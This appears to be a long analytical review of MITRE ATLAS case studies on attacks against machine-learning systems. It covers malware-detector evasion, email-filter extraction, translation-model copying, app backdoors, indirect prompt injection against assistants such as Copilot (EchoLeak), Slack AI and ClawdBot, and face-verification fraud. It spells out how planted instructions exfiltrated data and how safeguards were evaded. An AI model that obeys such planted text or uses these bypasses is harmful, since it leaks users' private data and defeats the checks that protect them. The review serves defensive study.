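MITRE attributes the bypass to the second model overriding the first. Skylight says the second model only led the researchers to the game, and the strings then fooled the main network. Removing the override would therefore not have repaired the network's bias.

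Skylight reported success with all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019. In a larger test of 384 malicious files, 340 (88.54%) passed as benign when the researchers appended the strings several times. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning about the flaw, puts the reported success rate at about 85% and adds that Cylance's internal tests found 50%. It doesn't identify the files Cylance used, so readers can't tell which figure is more typical. Even 50% is high for a method that doesn't require rewriting the malware.

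Skylight published without first informing Cylance, as Loeb reported in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (2019), so the company had no chance to prepare a fix. BlackBerry (2019) confirmed that there was a problem, but on 21 July it denied that this was "a universal bypass as reported". It said the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances.

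BlackBerry was right that the method did not work on every file. Its point about a single component is less convincing, because Skylight also ran some of the disguised programs on machines protected by Cylance, and no other part of the product stopped them.

Cylance added checks for tampering to the software that reads files, adjusted the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It told the CERT Coordination Center that the flaw was "fully remediated". The centre expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular strings and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features. On 7 September Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the firm that the business edition was fixed, but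 Skylight could not check this.

Skylight presented the work at a conference in Sydney and named the game that same day, which is probably why MITRE gives the attack a late date.

Skylight's success with one set of strings can't be repeated against every detector. Kaspersky looked for a single "universal" section that would make its test network miss any malicious file, and the best one removed only 17% of detections. Choosing from several sections raised this to between 25% and 30%. Cylance's network seems to have had an unusually strong bias, and attackers could find it because the product contained the whole model.

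### Proof Pudding: copying an email filter from its scores

Proofpoint sells a system that filters a company's incoming email. In September 2019 Will Pearce and Nick Landers of Silent Break Security presented an attack on it at the DerbyCon security conference. The talk's listing, DerbyCon's *42* (2019), presents it as a guide to using machine learning for offensive security. The code that Pearce and Landers released as *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019) is better known as Proof Pudding. MITRE divides the attack into five steps:

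1. The researchers noticed that Proofpoint wrote its models' scores into email headers, which most people never look at.
2. They sent many emails through the system and collected the scores from the headers.
3. They chose one score, "mlxlogscore", which was related to the system's scores for spam and phishing. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer emails. They trained a small neural network to predict it from the words in an email, ignoring their order.
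4. They searched this copy for the words with the most influence. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" were among those that scored well, while "software", "99" and "unsub" scored badly.
5. They used what they had learned to write malicious emails, and the real system gave these emails favourable scores.

Only the second and fifth steps involved Proofpoint's live system.

The flaw has an entry in the standard public list of software vulnerabilities. That entry, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, says an attacker could write emails that get better scores "with a goal of delivering malicious emails". This is more cautious than the ATLAS record, which says the researchers bypassed the protection system.

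The cautious wording fits better with the vendor's reply. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint says that the copied score was an interim value in its spam engine, that the product did not use it directly to block spam, and that the engine played no part in detecting viruses. The researchers could therefore improve a real score, but it is less clear how many emails reached an inbox when they would otherwise have been blocked. MITRE gives neither a success rate nor the number of emails the researchers sent.

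Proofpoint acknowledged that the flaw affected every version of its Email Protection product but rated its severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. It said most customers also used a newer engine that nobody could copy from a batch of old scores, because it updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. The company gave no test results to support that claim.

Proofpoint's advice to customers shows how an outsider could obtain the scores. An attacker could write to a nonexistent address, and the customer's mail server might return the message with the scores in the header. Proofpoint recommended a setting that rejects such messages before they reach the mail server. It said customers could also stop adding the scores to emails without making the product less effective. It announced no change to the model.

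### Imitating translation services

Proofpoint's customers could hide their scores, but a translation service has to show users its output. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) trained copies of Google's, Bing's and Systran's translation models on the services' public output.

The three Berkeley researchers began by copying models they had trained themselves. The copies came close to the originals even when they had a different internal design or were trained on text about different subjects. Their translations also resembled those of the originals, scoring up to 70.5 on BLEU, which measures how closely one translation matches another on a scale from 0 to 100. Two models trained on identical data from different random starting points scored only 62.1 when compared with each other.

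The team then sent about 4.5 million English sentences to each commercial service and trained a copy on the German translations it returned. It tested the copies on news articles, comparing their output with human translations. The team also copied Google's Nepali-to-English translation. On that task, the copy scored 22.0, Google 22.1 and the best public system 15.1.

The researchers estimated that the English–German data would have cost $12,803 from Google or $6,000 from Bing at the official rates. Collecting it through a service's free website would have taken about 6,200 hours of computer time at five seconds a sentence, which would have cost about $10 on the cheapest rented machines. An attacker could finish sooner by spreading the work over many machines. These estimates exclude the cost of training the copy.

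The researchers also used their copy to prepare attacks. Because they could see its internal workings, they could calculate which word change would do most to push a translation towards a chosen error. At each position in a sentence, they tried the 50 most promising replacements, kept the best one and repeated the process. They then submitted the resulting sentences to the real services.

In one type of attack, the researchers tried to replace a word in the translation with its opposite. In another, they looked for gibberish that the service would translate as a threat or an obscenity. The last two columns of the table show how many of the attacks that fooled the copy also fooled the service.

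| Service | Service's BLEU | Copy's BLEU | Word swaps that carried over | Gibberish that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 22.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 23.0% | 11.0% |

The word swaps did not always fool even the copy. Counting those failures, the attack worked on about 19% of sentences for Google, 18% for Systran and 10% for Bing. Even these low rates are enough for an attacker who needs only one bad translation and can discard the failures. The copies helped, since attacks prepared on a model trained on ordinary public data carried over to Google only 8.8% of the time.

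Two other attacks each used a fixed phrase that worked on many sentences. Adding the German word "Siehe" ("see") seven times made Systran's translations almost unrelated to the ones it produced without the addition. Another phrase made Bing leave out the phrase and whatever followed it in 76 of 100 tests. An attacker could use this to hide part of a message from a reader or filter that relied on the translation.

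Wallace and colleagues reported the problems to all three companies and offered them a defence. The service would sometimes give a slightly different translation, chosen to mislead a copy during training. In a trial on the researchers' own models, the defence lowered the copy's score from 34.5 to 32.7, but it also lowered the original's from 34.6 to 33.8. The share of gibberish attacks that carried over fell from 38% to 27%. A company might reasonably decline the defence because it worsens translations and requires more computing, yet gives only partial protection.

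In August 2019, researchers at Brown University rebuilt OpenAI's language model GPT-2 without querying it. They used its published description, a similar public model and a recreated dataset. OpenAI was still withholding the full version for fear of misuse. MITRE includes the case because a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same, but the researchers did not attack or fool any product.

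### A printed patch and altered phone apps

Two further exercises carried out attacks in the physical world, where the attacker does not control exactly what the camera sees. In the first, MITRE's red team attacked a commercial face identification service. The team used a valid account to find out which people the service could recognise. It then trained a proxy model on open data and designed a visual pattern to make the model mistake one person for another.

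A pattern that works on a screen may fail when printed and photographed from a different angle. The team therefore optimised the pattern over many simulated variations, a method called expectation over transformation. The team then printed the result, placed it in view of the camera and caused the misidentifications it wanted. MITRE doesn't name the service or say how often the patch worked, so the test shows only that the attack succeeded at least once against a live product.

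The second exercise concerned models stored inside Android apps. In *DeepPayload* (2021), Li, Hua, Wang and colleagues showed how to add a backdoor to a finished model without retraining it. They attached a small detector for a chosen visual trigger. When the trigger appears, the altered model gives the attacker's chosen answer instead of its normal output. Otherwise it works as before, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything.

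The researchers tested the method on five models and on real-world samples from 30 users. They also collected apps from the Google Play store and found 54 that were vulnerable. According to MITRE, these included apps for recognising banknotes, parental control, face authentication and financial services. An attacker needs only a general set of images and a few photographs of the trigger, not the original training data.

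The researchers altered their own copies of real apps. To harm anyone, an attacker would also have to get an altered app onto the victim's phone. MITRE describes this step as what would have to happen "in practice", and the researchers did not carry it out. The figure of 54 therefore counts apps whose models an attacker could modify. It doesn't mean that those apps contained a backdoor or that an attacker could break into them remotely.

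### Leaks, costs and later developments

Several of these attacks relied on information that the vendor did not need to disclose. Cylance's logs showed each file's score, and Proofpoint's email headers contained similar information. Removing such information is easier than making a model resistant to misleading inputs. Limiting the number of queries would also help. Wallace and colleagues noted that many public translation websites had no limits, though they thought limits would slow copying but not prevent it.

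The costs are harder to compare because neither team's account includes the price of its skilled work. Berkeley's $10 paid for data, and Skylight's main purchase was a computer game. Once a team had published its result, others needed less skill to repeat the attack. The CERT Coordination Center warned that even unsophisticated attackers could use the Cylance bypass, since they only had to append some strings to a file, but it did not report that anyone had done so.

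These tests are not evidence of hostile use. To show that copying was a practical concern, Wallace and colleagues cited Google's 2011 complaint that Bing had copied its search results. That was a competitor's accusation about a different kind of product. ATLAS has since added incidents in which real attackers reportedly used similar methods, including the phishing pages with altered logos and the distillation of Claude.

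The specific tricks in these tests are now mostly of historical interest. Vendors retrain their models, so a list of strings that fooled Cylance in 2019 is weak evidence about current products. Researchers also have better public material to test on. CrowdStrike's *EMBER2024*, presented in August 2025, describes a dataset for training and testing malware detectors, along with 14 benchmark models, and treats evasive malware as a main concern. It also explains that such datasets are rare because security companies have to protect their customers' privacy and don't want to show attackers what their products can detect.

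That secrecy may be getting harder to maintain. Skylight had to work through thousands of lines of deliberately obscured code before it understood how Cylance scored a file. *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (Elze, 2026) argues that language models are already useful for this kind of work and are making it easier to understand the security products that organisations rely on. Skylight's original strings are out of date, but if that is right, a similar attack now takes less skill and time to develop than it did in 2019.

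## Demonstrations against chatbots and AI agents

MITRE ATLAS (2026) contains 38 exercises dated 2023 or later, and 30 of them target products built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot assistants and AI coding tools. A 31st is borderline because the attack reaches people through a tampered download, in which researchers hid instructions in the template files that come with the model.

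In 21 of the 30 cases, the researchers planted instructions in content the model would read while working for someone else, a technique called indirect prompt injection. These cases leave little doubt that the technique worked against widely used products. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would work against ordinary users, and they don't show that criminals were using it.

### How planted instructions work

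A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one run of text, and any part of that text can act as an instruction. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that this is hard to prevent because a program can check that structured data has the right form, but no equally strict check exists for ordinary prose.

In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Slack AI, an assistant for workplace chat, that shows the usual sequence:

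1. The attacker, who had an ordinary account, posted a message in a public channel. The wording made the assistant likely to retrieve it when a colleague asked for a particular access key.
2. The colleague asked Slack AI for the key. The assistant retrieved the attacker's message, along with the real key from a private channel that the attacker could not open.
3. Following the planted instructions, the assistant put the key inside the address of a link that looked like a request to log in again.
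4. Clicking the link sent the key to the attacker's server.

The attacker never entered the private channel. The assistant did, using the colleague's permissions.

Emails carried the instructions in six of the 21 cases, web pages in five and documents in three. The other seven used a chat message, a support ticket, a calendar invitation, content on the code-sharing site GitHub, a coding tool's settings file, an add-on and the description of a software tool. The victim may not need to open anything. The security company Zenity found that Microsoft 365 Copilot indexed every email a user received, read or unread.

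The planted instructions can often get the data out just by making the assistant include an image in its answer, with the data written into the image's web address. The user's software fetches the image automatically, and the request delivers the data to the attacker. The blog Embrace the Red showed this method extracting conversations from ChatGPT in May 2023 and from Google's Bard that November.

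Other attacks misused the assistant's tools or its answers. Zenity made Copilot give the attacker's bank details to a user who was preparing a transfer. SafeBreach, another security company, used a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini operate lights, windows and a boiler in a connected home. Radware planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, where they persisted from one chat to the next. It also showed that a compromised assistant could email the same instructions to the victim's contacts.

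In four of the nine cases without planted content, the attacker typed instructions directly into the system. Three relied on ordinary weaknesses in the software around the model, and in one, malware used public assistants to relay its messages. The last exploited ChatGPT's tendency to recommend software packages that don't exist. Researchers uploaded an empty package under one of the invented names and counted more than 30,000 downloads.

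### MathGPT

MathGPT used the language model GPT-3 to turn a maths question into Python code, then ran the code and displayed the answer. In January 2023 Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp experimented with the site, suspected that it would run whatever code the model wrote, and confirmed this with a harmless command. Stumpp then asked for code that would list the server's environment variables, which included the key the site used to pay for GPT-3. Another request produced an endless loop, and the site hung until the server restarted.

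This is strong evidence because the service was live, the key was real and the site stopped working. However, Stumpp was both the user and the attacker, so the case is not evidence about planted instructions. The basic mistake, running untrusted code on a machine that held the site's secrets, was also an old one in software security. Isolating that code from the key would have prevented the theft.

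Many other applications had the same weakness. Researchers from three universities in China and Australia found 20 flaws in 11 toolkits for building language-model applications. The flaws let an attacker run code, and the researchers demonstrated attacks on applications that were already online. In May 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described a related flaw in Semantic Kernel, the company's toolkit for building agents.

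### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search a user's emails, files and messages. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of Aim Security, built an attack that used a single email to extract this material. According to Reddy and Gujral, who analysed the attack but did not discover it, the email had to get past four safeguards:

- **A filter for injected instructions.** The researchers worded the email as a normal business request to its human recipient, and the filter missed it.
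- **The removal of outside links from answers.** Copilot recognised the usual way of writing a link but not an alternative notation. At this stage the victim would still have had to click.
- **The need for a click.** The researchers replaced the link with an image, which the user's software fetches by itself.
- **A list of approved sites for images.** A Microsoft Teams service was on the list and would fetch any address passed to it, so it relayed the request to the attacker.

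The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the user would have had little reason to suspect a leak.

Google's Bard had a very similar vulnerability in 2023. It blocked images from unknown sites but allowed Google's own domains, where Embrace the Red could host a script. Microsoft also had an earlier warning about Copilot itself. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an email attack that researchers found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. The attack put inbox data in a link, but the victim had to click it.

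EchoLeak is called a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't need to open the email or follow a link. The attack works only if the victim asks Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email. Reddy and Gujral also assume that the email gets past the company's spam filter. Both conditions are realistic, but an attacker couldn't be sure when the leak would happen or what it would contain.

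The flaw is listed in the public vulnerability list as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, and customers did not need to act.

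Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against customers. The company is probably best placed to know, but outsiders can't easily check. Reddy and Gujral exaggerate when they call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized" to take data from an AI system in use. Nobody is known to have used it as a weapon, and the attacks on ChatGPT and Bard had already taken data from live products. EchoLeak was more serious than those attacks because it could reach a company's internal files without anyone clicking anything.

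### The Copilot Studio agent

In their June 2025 test, Zenity's researchers attacked an agent they had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents. They modelled it on a customer service agent built by the consulting firm McKinsey. Zenity's agent read incoming emails, looked up each customer's history and forwarded the request to a suitable consultant.

The researchers first emailed an inbox with instructions to reply to an address they chose. The reply confirmed that an agent was reading the inbox and could send emails. Further messages showed that the agent could also open a file of customer accounts and retrieve records from Salesforce, a customer database. The researchers then told the agent to collect everything and email it to them, and the agent did.

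Microsoft acknowledged the problem and fixed it, which suggests that Zenity's setup was only partly responsible for the weakness. But Zenity decided what the agent could do. An agent that could see only the relevant customer's records, or send emails only within the company, would have leaked much less. The test therefore can't show that McKinsey's agent was vulnerable, or how many companies had given an agent such broad access.

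### ClawdBot and its add-ons

ClawdBot, now called OpenClaw, is an AI agent that runs on its owner's machine and can use chat accounts, files and a command line. Users extend it with "skills", add-ons that contain instructions for doing a task. In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly published a poisoned skill that made ClawdBot run a command that contacted O'Reilly's server.

Of the four cases, this one gives the best evidence of how users behave, because 16 strangers found the skill and ran it on their own systems in its first eight hours. O'Reilly's command only showed them a warning, but it could as easily have installed malware. The sample is small, though, and early users of an experimental agent may be unusually willing to try things. The count also doesn't show how many people looked at the skill and decided not to run it.

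The other three ClawdBot cases involved real weaknesses but no such group of users:

- O'Reilly used a search engine for internet-connected devices to find the exposed control panels. They gave access to keys for services including Anthropic, Telegram and Slack, and in at least one case to full control of the isolated environment where the agent ran.
- The security company DepthFirst showed that a victim who clicked a malicious link could lose control of the agent. The attack stole a login token, switched off the agent's requests for confirmation and then ran commands on the victim's computer.
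- HiddenLayer, another security company, used a web page to make the agent run a script. The script added lasting instructions, through which the attacker could send new commands.

Only the poisoned skill and HiddenLayer's web page relied on fooling the model. The cases involving the control panels and the malicious link were conventional security failures, which the agent's broad permissions made worse.

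Three days after MITRE entered the four cases, Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, announced that an analysis had deduced which techniques "adversaries rely on". Sundar calls the cases "incidents", but ATLAS labels all four as exercises. Because the attackers were researchers, comparing the cases can't establish which techniques real adversaries rely on, though it can reveal steps that several attacks share, which helps defenders decide what to block first.

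### What a test account can establish

A test account on a commercial service normally runs the same software as a customer's account, so an attack that works there would probably have worked on a customer with the same settings at the time. Microsoft treated EchoLeak as critical even though it had no known victims. Using a harmless script doesn't weaken a demonstration much either. When Embrace the Red made Anthropic's Claude download and run a script, the script only opened a calculator, but the same method could have delivered a malicious one.

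The success rate is harder to judge. Language models can respond differently to the same request, and Zenity developed its bank-details attack by trial and error on a separate copy of Copilot. A video of an attack that succeeds once in 50 attempts can look the same as a video of one that succeeds every time. One success in 50 might be enough for a criminal who can send thousands of emails, but a company assessing its own risk needs to know the actual rate.

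An attack's success can also depend on settings and users. Backslash Security showed that a malicious web page could make the coding assistant Cursor try to send out a victim's credentials. The researchers had written the tool that fetched the page, and Cursor asked the user for approval before running the command, so the attack worked only if the user agreed. Some users would, particularly after approving many harmless commands, but the demonstration didn't measure how many.

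### How vendors responded

MITRE's descriptions give a vendor's response in ten of the 30 cases. Silence in the other 20 doesn't mean that the vendor did nothing.

| Case | Response recorded by MITRE |
|---|---|
| MathGPT | Filtered some prompts and replaced the key |
| Google Bard: conversations sent out through images | Fixed |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: false bank details | Microsoft said it was investigating |
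| Copilot Studio agent | Fixed, though other prompts may still work |
| EchoLeak | Fixed |
| Lenovo support chatbot: theft of a staff member's login session | Lenovo reported corrective action |
| Semantic Kernel: commands run through a search tool | Fixed |
| Claude Code on GitHub: exposure of secret keys | Anthropic fixed it six days after the report |
| Hidden instructions in coding assistants' settings files | Cursor: the user's responsibility. GitHub: added a warning about hidden text |
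| Login tokens taken from desktop chat applications | Anthropic and OpenAI: closed as informational. Microsoft: no security boundary crossed |

Vendors generally accepted responsibility when an outsider could attack a service or product remotely, but were less willing to do so when the attacker needed a foothold on the victim's computer or the user had brought in the malicious file.

"Closed as informational" means the company noted the report but did not treat the problem as a flaw to fix. That was a defensible response to Lumia Security's theft of login tokens, since an intruder who can read a computer's memory can already do a great deal of damage. But OpenAI also said the fix was up to Microsoft, which did not consider the problem a vulnerability, so neither company fixed it.

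Cursor's answer is less convincing because the security company Pillar had hidden its instructions in invisible characters, so even a careful user could read the whole settings file without noticing them. GitHub's warning at least gives users a chance to spot the problem.

The fixes tend to block one method of attack but leave the model just as likely to follow planted text. For example, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from building web addresses out of private data. Radware got around this by supplying a ready-made address for each character and having ChatGPT visit them in turn to spell out the data. Google had barred Gemini from using sensitive tools in the same turn that it read untrusted content. In February 2024, Embrace the Red evaded that rule by delaying the action until the user's next message, and SafeBreach's attack in August 2025 used a similar delay.

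A more thorough defence would separate outside material from internal data. Reddy and Gujral recommend this and report that Microsoft added options to keep external communications out of some Copilot tasks. However, the assistant may then ignore useful emails from customers and suppliers.

### Who runs the demonstrations

Security companies carried out 16 of the 30 exercises. Independent researchers did eight, including five by Embrace the Red, and academic teams did three. Microsoft's security researchers did two, one on Microsoft's own software and one on Anthropic's. The news site Cybernews did the remaining one, a test of Lenovo's chatbot.

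Security companies' results can be accurate despite the companies' commercial interest, and a vendor's fix is good independent support for them. Of the 16 cases from security companies, MITRE's descriptions report a fix in only two, EchoLeak and the Copilot Studio agent, and other prompts may still work against the Copilot Studio agent. For most of the other cases, readers depend largely on the company's own account.

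Commercial interest can still affect how a company presents its work. Trend Micro wrote that its ATLAS case on exposed software registries was based on "a real-world data poisoning attack". MITRE labels the case an exercise, and its steps describe how an adversary could have altered the models, not an actual attack.

The choice of targets is also skewed, because researchers get more attention for breaking into ChatGPT or Copilot than into an obscure company's support agent, even if that agent may have weaker protection. The collection is therefore better evidence about famous products than about the assistants that companies build for themselves.

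### Evidence of criminal use

None of the 18 incidents in ATLAS involved planted text taking over a deployed assistant. The Skynet malware contained a message aimed at AI-based detectors, but the message failed in tests. The attackers in the Amazon Q and Postmark cases tampered with software instead.

Reports from outside ATLAS show that hostile attempts do occur. Unit 42 documented some in *Fooling AI Agents*, published on 3 March 2026. VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* says the team identified 22 techniques for building the hidden instructions and found what it believed was the first observed use of such instructions to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Like the early attacks on malware detectors, this attempt aimed to make a model approve something it should have rejected.

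Google searched the public web for known prompt injection patterns to find out whether attackers were using them. Its search drew on a collection of 2–3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which also reports a separate search by the security company Forcepoint. Both searches found real examples. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a machine-generated summary of ten such examples, lists aims including making fraudulent payments, stealing keys and deleting data. Several sites shared the same templates, which suggests that some attackers were using common tools.

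A search of web pages can find planted text and reveal what somebody wanted an agent to do, but not whether any agent did it. It also can't cover private emails, which were the most common way of delivering planted text in the ATLAS exercises.

Rescana, a security company, makes the most direct claim of a loss. It says that Zscaler and others observed attacks with confirmed cryptocurrency payments. The scam used a website that supplied a fake access key, and it worked on several current models in controlled tests. If deployed agents made those payments, criminals have already carried out the kind of attack that the exercises demonstrated. But Rescana is reporting other companies' findings, so the claim deserves some caution.

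Large losses seem to have been rare, at least until the spring. CraftedSignal (2026) knew of no high-profile catastrophe at the scale of a large company as of May. CanIPhish's *How Attackers Are Targeting AI Assistants And Copilots* notes that many of the best-known examples come from researchers, not from criminals who succeeded against a business. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) still warned in November about what an assistant "could" expose by reading a malicious email, PDF or calendar invitation.

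The 2026 evidence therefore shows mainly that malicious attackers, not just researchers, now try this method. It is much weaker evidence that they have succeeded against company assistants like those in the ATLAS exercises.

The shortage of known victims is only weak reassurance, because some of these attacks would be hard to notice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The agent sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might not have appeared in the victim's browser or company network logs, and the company might have had nothing to report.

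## Fraud against face verification

Banks, government offices and apps use face verification to confirm people's identities remotely. A full check tests whether the identity document or details are genuine, whether the face in a new photo or video matches the one on record, and whether a live person is in front of the camera (the liveness check).

Besides MITRE's own test with a printed patch, four ATLAS cases concern passing face verification under a false identity. Two are frauds that ended in prison sentences, one in Shanghai and one in California. They are the collection's best evidence that criminals have beaten a deployed AI system for money, although there is little reason to think the face matching failed in either. The other two are ProKYC, a deepfake tool on sale to criminals, and an exercise by iProov, which sells face verification.

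| Case | Document or details | Face match | Liveness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera hijack, Shanghai | Real people's details, bought | Right: the video showed the person named | Wrong: nobody was in front of the camera |
| ID.me, California | Forged licences, accepted | Right: licence and selfie showed the same man | Not at issue: he took part in person |
| iProov exercise | A chosen victim's details | Wrong: the face was a digital imitation | Wrong: the video did not come from the camera |

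ProKYC is not in the table because MITRE describes no actual use of it.

### The camera hijack

The fullest public account of the Shanghai fraud is by Lan (2021), in *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏*, a newspaper article that draws on prosecutors and quotes one of the suspects. The group wanted to register shell companies that could issue invoices, and the government platform for registering them required a face scan. Some members specialised in getting past it:

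1. They bought other people's high-definition portraits and identity details for 30 yuan (about $4.60) a set.
2. They put each portrait through an app that animates still photos, which made the face nod, shake, blink and open its mouth.
3. They loaded the resulting video onto a specially altered phone.
4. When the platform asked for a face scan, the phone's camera did not start. The platform received the video instead and accepted it as a live person.

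The group also beat the face check on an app that manages electronic business licences. They then added a clerk's identity to a company's licence, and the invoice sellers used the licence in the clerk's name.

The trick works because an app gets camera images through the phone's operating system, not directly from the camera, and whoever controls the operating system can supply any images they like. In the MITRE record, the attackers used cheap phones with a customised version of Android and a "virtual camera" program that played the video. Biometric Update's *Here's the newest camera hack fraudsters are using to beat facial recognition* calls this camera injection. The injected material can be an old recording, a live face swap or a complete fabrication.

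Attackers can also hold a photo, a mask or a printed patch like MITRE's up to a real camera, but this is usually harder to get right than injecting a video, which reaches the app exactly as the attacker made it.

The liveness check failed, partly because the movements it requested were predictable enough for an app to prepare them in advance. The platform also accepted the phone's pictures without checking that they came from its camera. A better face matcher would not have stopped the fraud, because the video showed the face of the person whose details the group had entered, so a match was the correct result.

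Some of the technical detail in the ATLAS record may not come from the Shanghai case. The original text, MITRE's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, already included the cheap phones, the customised Android and the virtual camera. But it described a general method, didn't mention Shanghai, tax or money, and listed its source as "None". The contributor worked at Ant/Alibaba Group. MITRE created the record in December 2020, a month before the prosecutors' January 2021 notice about the case, so it must have added the Shanghai story later. Combining the two is reasonable because the suspect's account closely fits the method, but investigators may not have established that this group carried out every step in the record.

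### What the $77 million was

According to MITRE's description, two people "were able to fraudulently collect $77 million". The Chinese reports give almost the same figure for the value of the invoices. According to Lan, several defendants issued invoices worth more than 500 million yuan in total, including tax. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* converts 500 million yuan to $76.2 million and also describes it as the value of the invoices. So do Zhu, in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*, and *Hitting back at hack attacks* (2023), an article from the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

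As other outlets repeated the story, they seem to have begun describing the 500 million yuan as the criminals' takings. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* relies on the South China Morning Post but says the pair allegedly "netted" that amount.

Chinese companies use official invoices to prove their expenses, so a false invoice lets the buyer claim a cost that never existed and pay less tax. The seller normally earns a fee that is a small fraction of the invoice amount. None of these accounts gives the sellers' fees or the tax that their customers avoided, but both were probably far below $77 million. The case still clearly affected a victim, because a government system accepted false registrations and the group used them to commit a crime.

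MITRE may also have merged two groups of people. It describes two individuals who set up a shell company and sent the invoices. The South China Morning Post names Wu and Zhou, whom prosecutors charged and who had been active since 2018. But *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (Yuan, 2021) reports the prosecutors' account, in which the people who beat the face checks enabled the invoice issuers' crime and had helped other customers in the same way. The court convicted them of infringing citizens' personal information, not of invoice fraud. Zhu reports that two people were imprisoned and fined up to 70,000 yuan (about $10,800) for forging face identification to issue the invoices. If these were the face-check specialists, the two individuals in ATLAS were suppliers to a larger fraud.

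The target is also uncertain. MITRE lists the Shanghai tax office's face recognition service, while Lan and Yuan refer more vaguely to a government services platform. The companies might have been registered on a different system from the one that issued the invoices.

### A trade in passing face checks

The suspects told investigators that they had beaten face verification in apps for government services, security, finance, payments and shopping. They charged between 25 and 300 yuan a job. Even at the top price, earning a million yuan would take more than 3,300 jobs, which is another reason to doubt that the specialists made anything close to the value of the invoices.

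Lan also found online groups of 100 to 300 members that offered such services. One seller asked 1,650 yuan (about $250) for a phone on which every installed app would accept a prepared video. An executive at a security company said some employees paid a hacker 30 yuan a month to get past the face check on their employer's attendance app. These claims come from sellers and competitors, and a demonstration video doesn't prove that the phone works as advertised. But a service this cheap suggests that the method was routine by early 2021.

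Prices were similar two years later. *The Living Dead* (Wang, Luo and Lau, 2023), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, reported that the black market offered an identity card or passport photo with high-quality portraits for $5 a set. Tutorial videos with software for making the animations cost $300.

Their own research covered 18 face recognition kits for Android. App developers can buy these kits instead of writing the software themselves, so one weak kit can expose many apps. The Chinese University of Hong Kong presents the Shanghai fraud as an example of the problem the team studied.

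*Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023), from Fudan University in Shanghai, studies systems in which the phone takes the pictures and a server verifies them. The Fudan group attacked the verification procedure around the learning models. The paper explains that earlier work had examined whether the models could withstand adversarial inputs and had neglected that procedure.

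Lan's article describes how RealAI, a company with roots at Tsinghua University, used an algorithm and a single photo to design a pair of patterned glasses. A researcher wearing them unlocked 19 models of smartphone in 15 minutes and got into more than ten financial and government apps. The attack made the matcher mistake one person for another, but a RealAI manager said that most attackers were targeting the liveness check and that attacks on the algorithm itself were only beginning to emerge.

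### ID.me: one man and many licences

During the Covid-19 pandemic, California's Employment Development Department paid unemployment benefits to people who applied online, and the private company ID.me verified their identities. The most reliable account of the fraud is *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, a May 2023 press release that the U.S. Attorney's Office based on court documents.

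Eric Jaklitsch collected names, birth dates and Social Security numbers from the dark web. Between October 2020 and December 2021 he filed at least 180 false claims, seeking more than $7.5 million. The department approved dozens of them, and its bank posted debit cards to addresses Jaklitsch controlled. He emptied the cards at cash machines. The loss was at least $3.4 million, which, unlike the Shanghai figure, is money the state paid out.

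Early reports gave much lower numbers. FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig* put the fraud at about $900,000, from at least 78 claims, roughly 68 of which succeeded. The larger totals in the press release are better to use because they date from the end of the case.

The sentence of six years and nine months also covers a separate fraud, so its length is a poor measure of how seriously the court took the deception of ID.me. In July and August 2020, Jaklitsch or his accomplices applied for pandemic business loans in the names of organisations without their consent, and received over $1.2 million. Applicants had to supply only minimal documents and affirm that the information was true.

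In their release, prosecutors say only that Jaklitsch submitted false information to ID.me. According to MITRE, he photographed himself in wigs, obtained forged driver's licences that combined these photos with the stolen details, and uploaded each licence with a selfie in the same wig. ID.me's system read the licence, checked whether it was authentic, and compared its photo with the selfie.

The licence photo and the selfie both showed Jaklitsch, so a matcher that accepted them was correct. This makes it hard to defend FindBiometrics' view that the case is a new reason to question the accuracy of face verification. The matcher could have exposed him only by comparing the selfie with a genuine photo of the identity's owner or with the selfies from his other applications, and MITRE mentions no such comparison.

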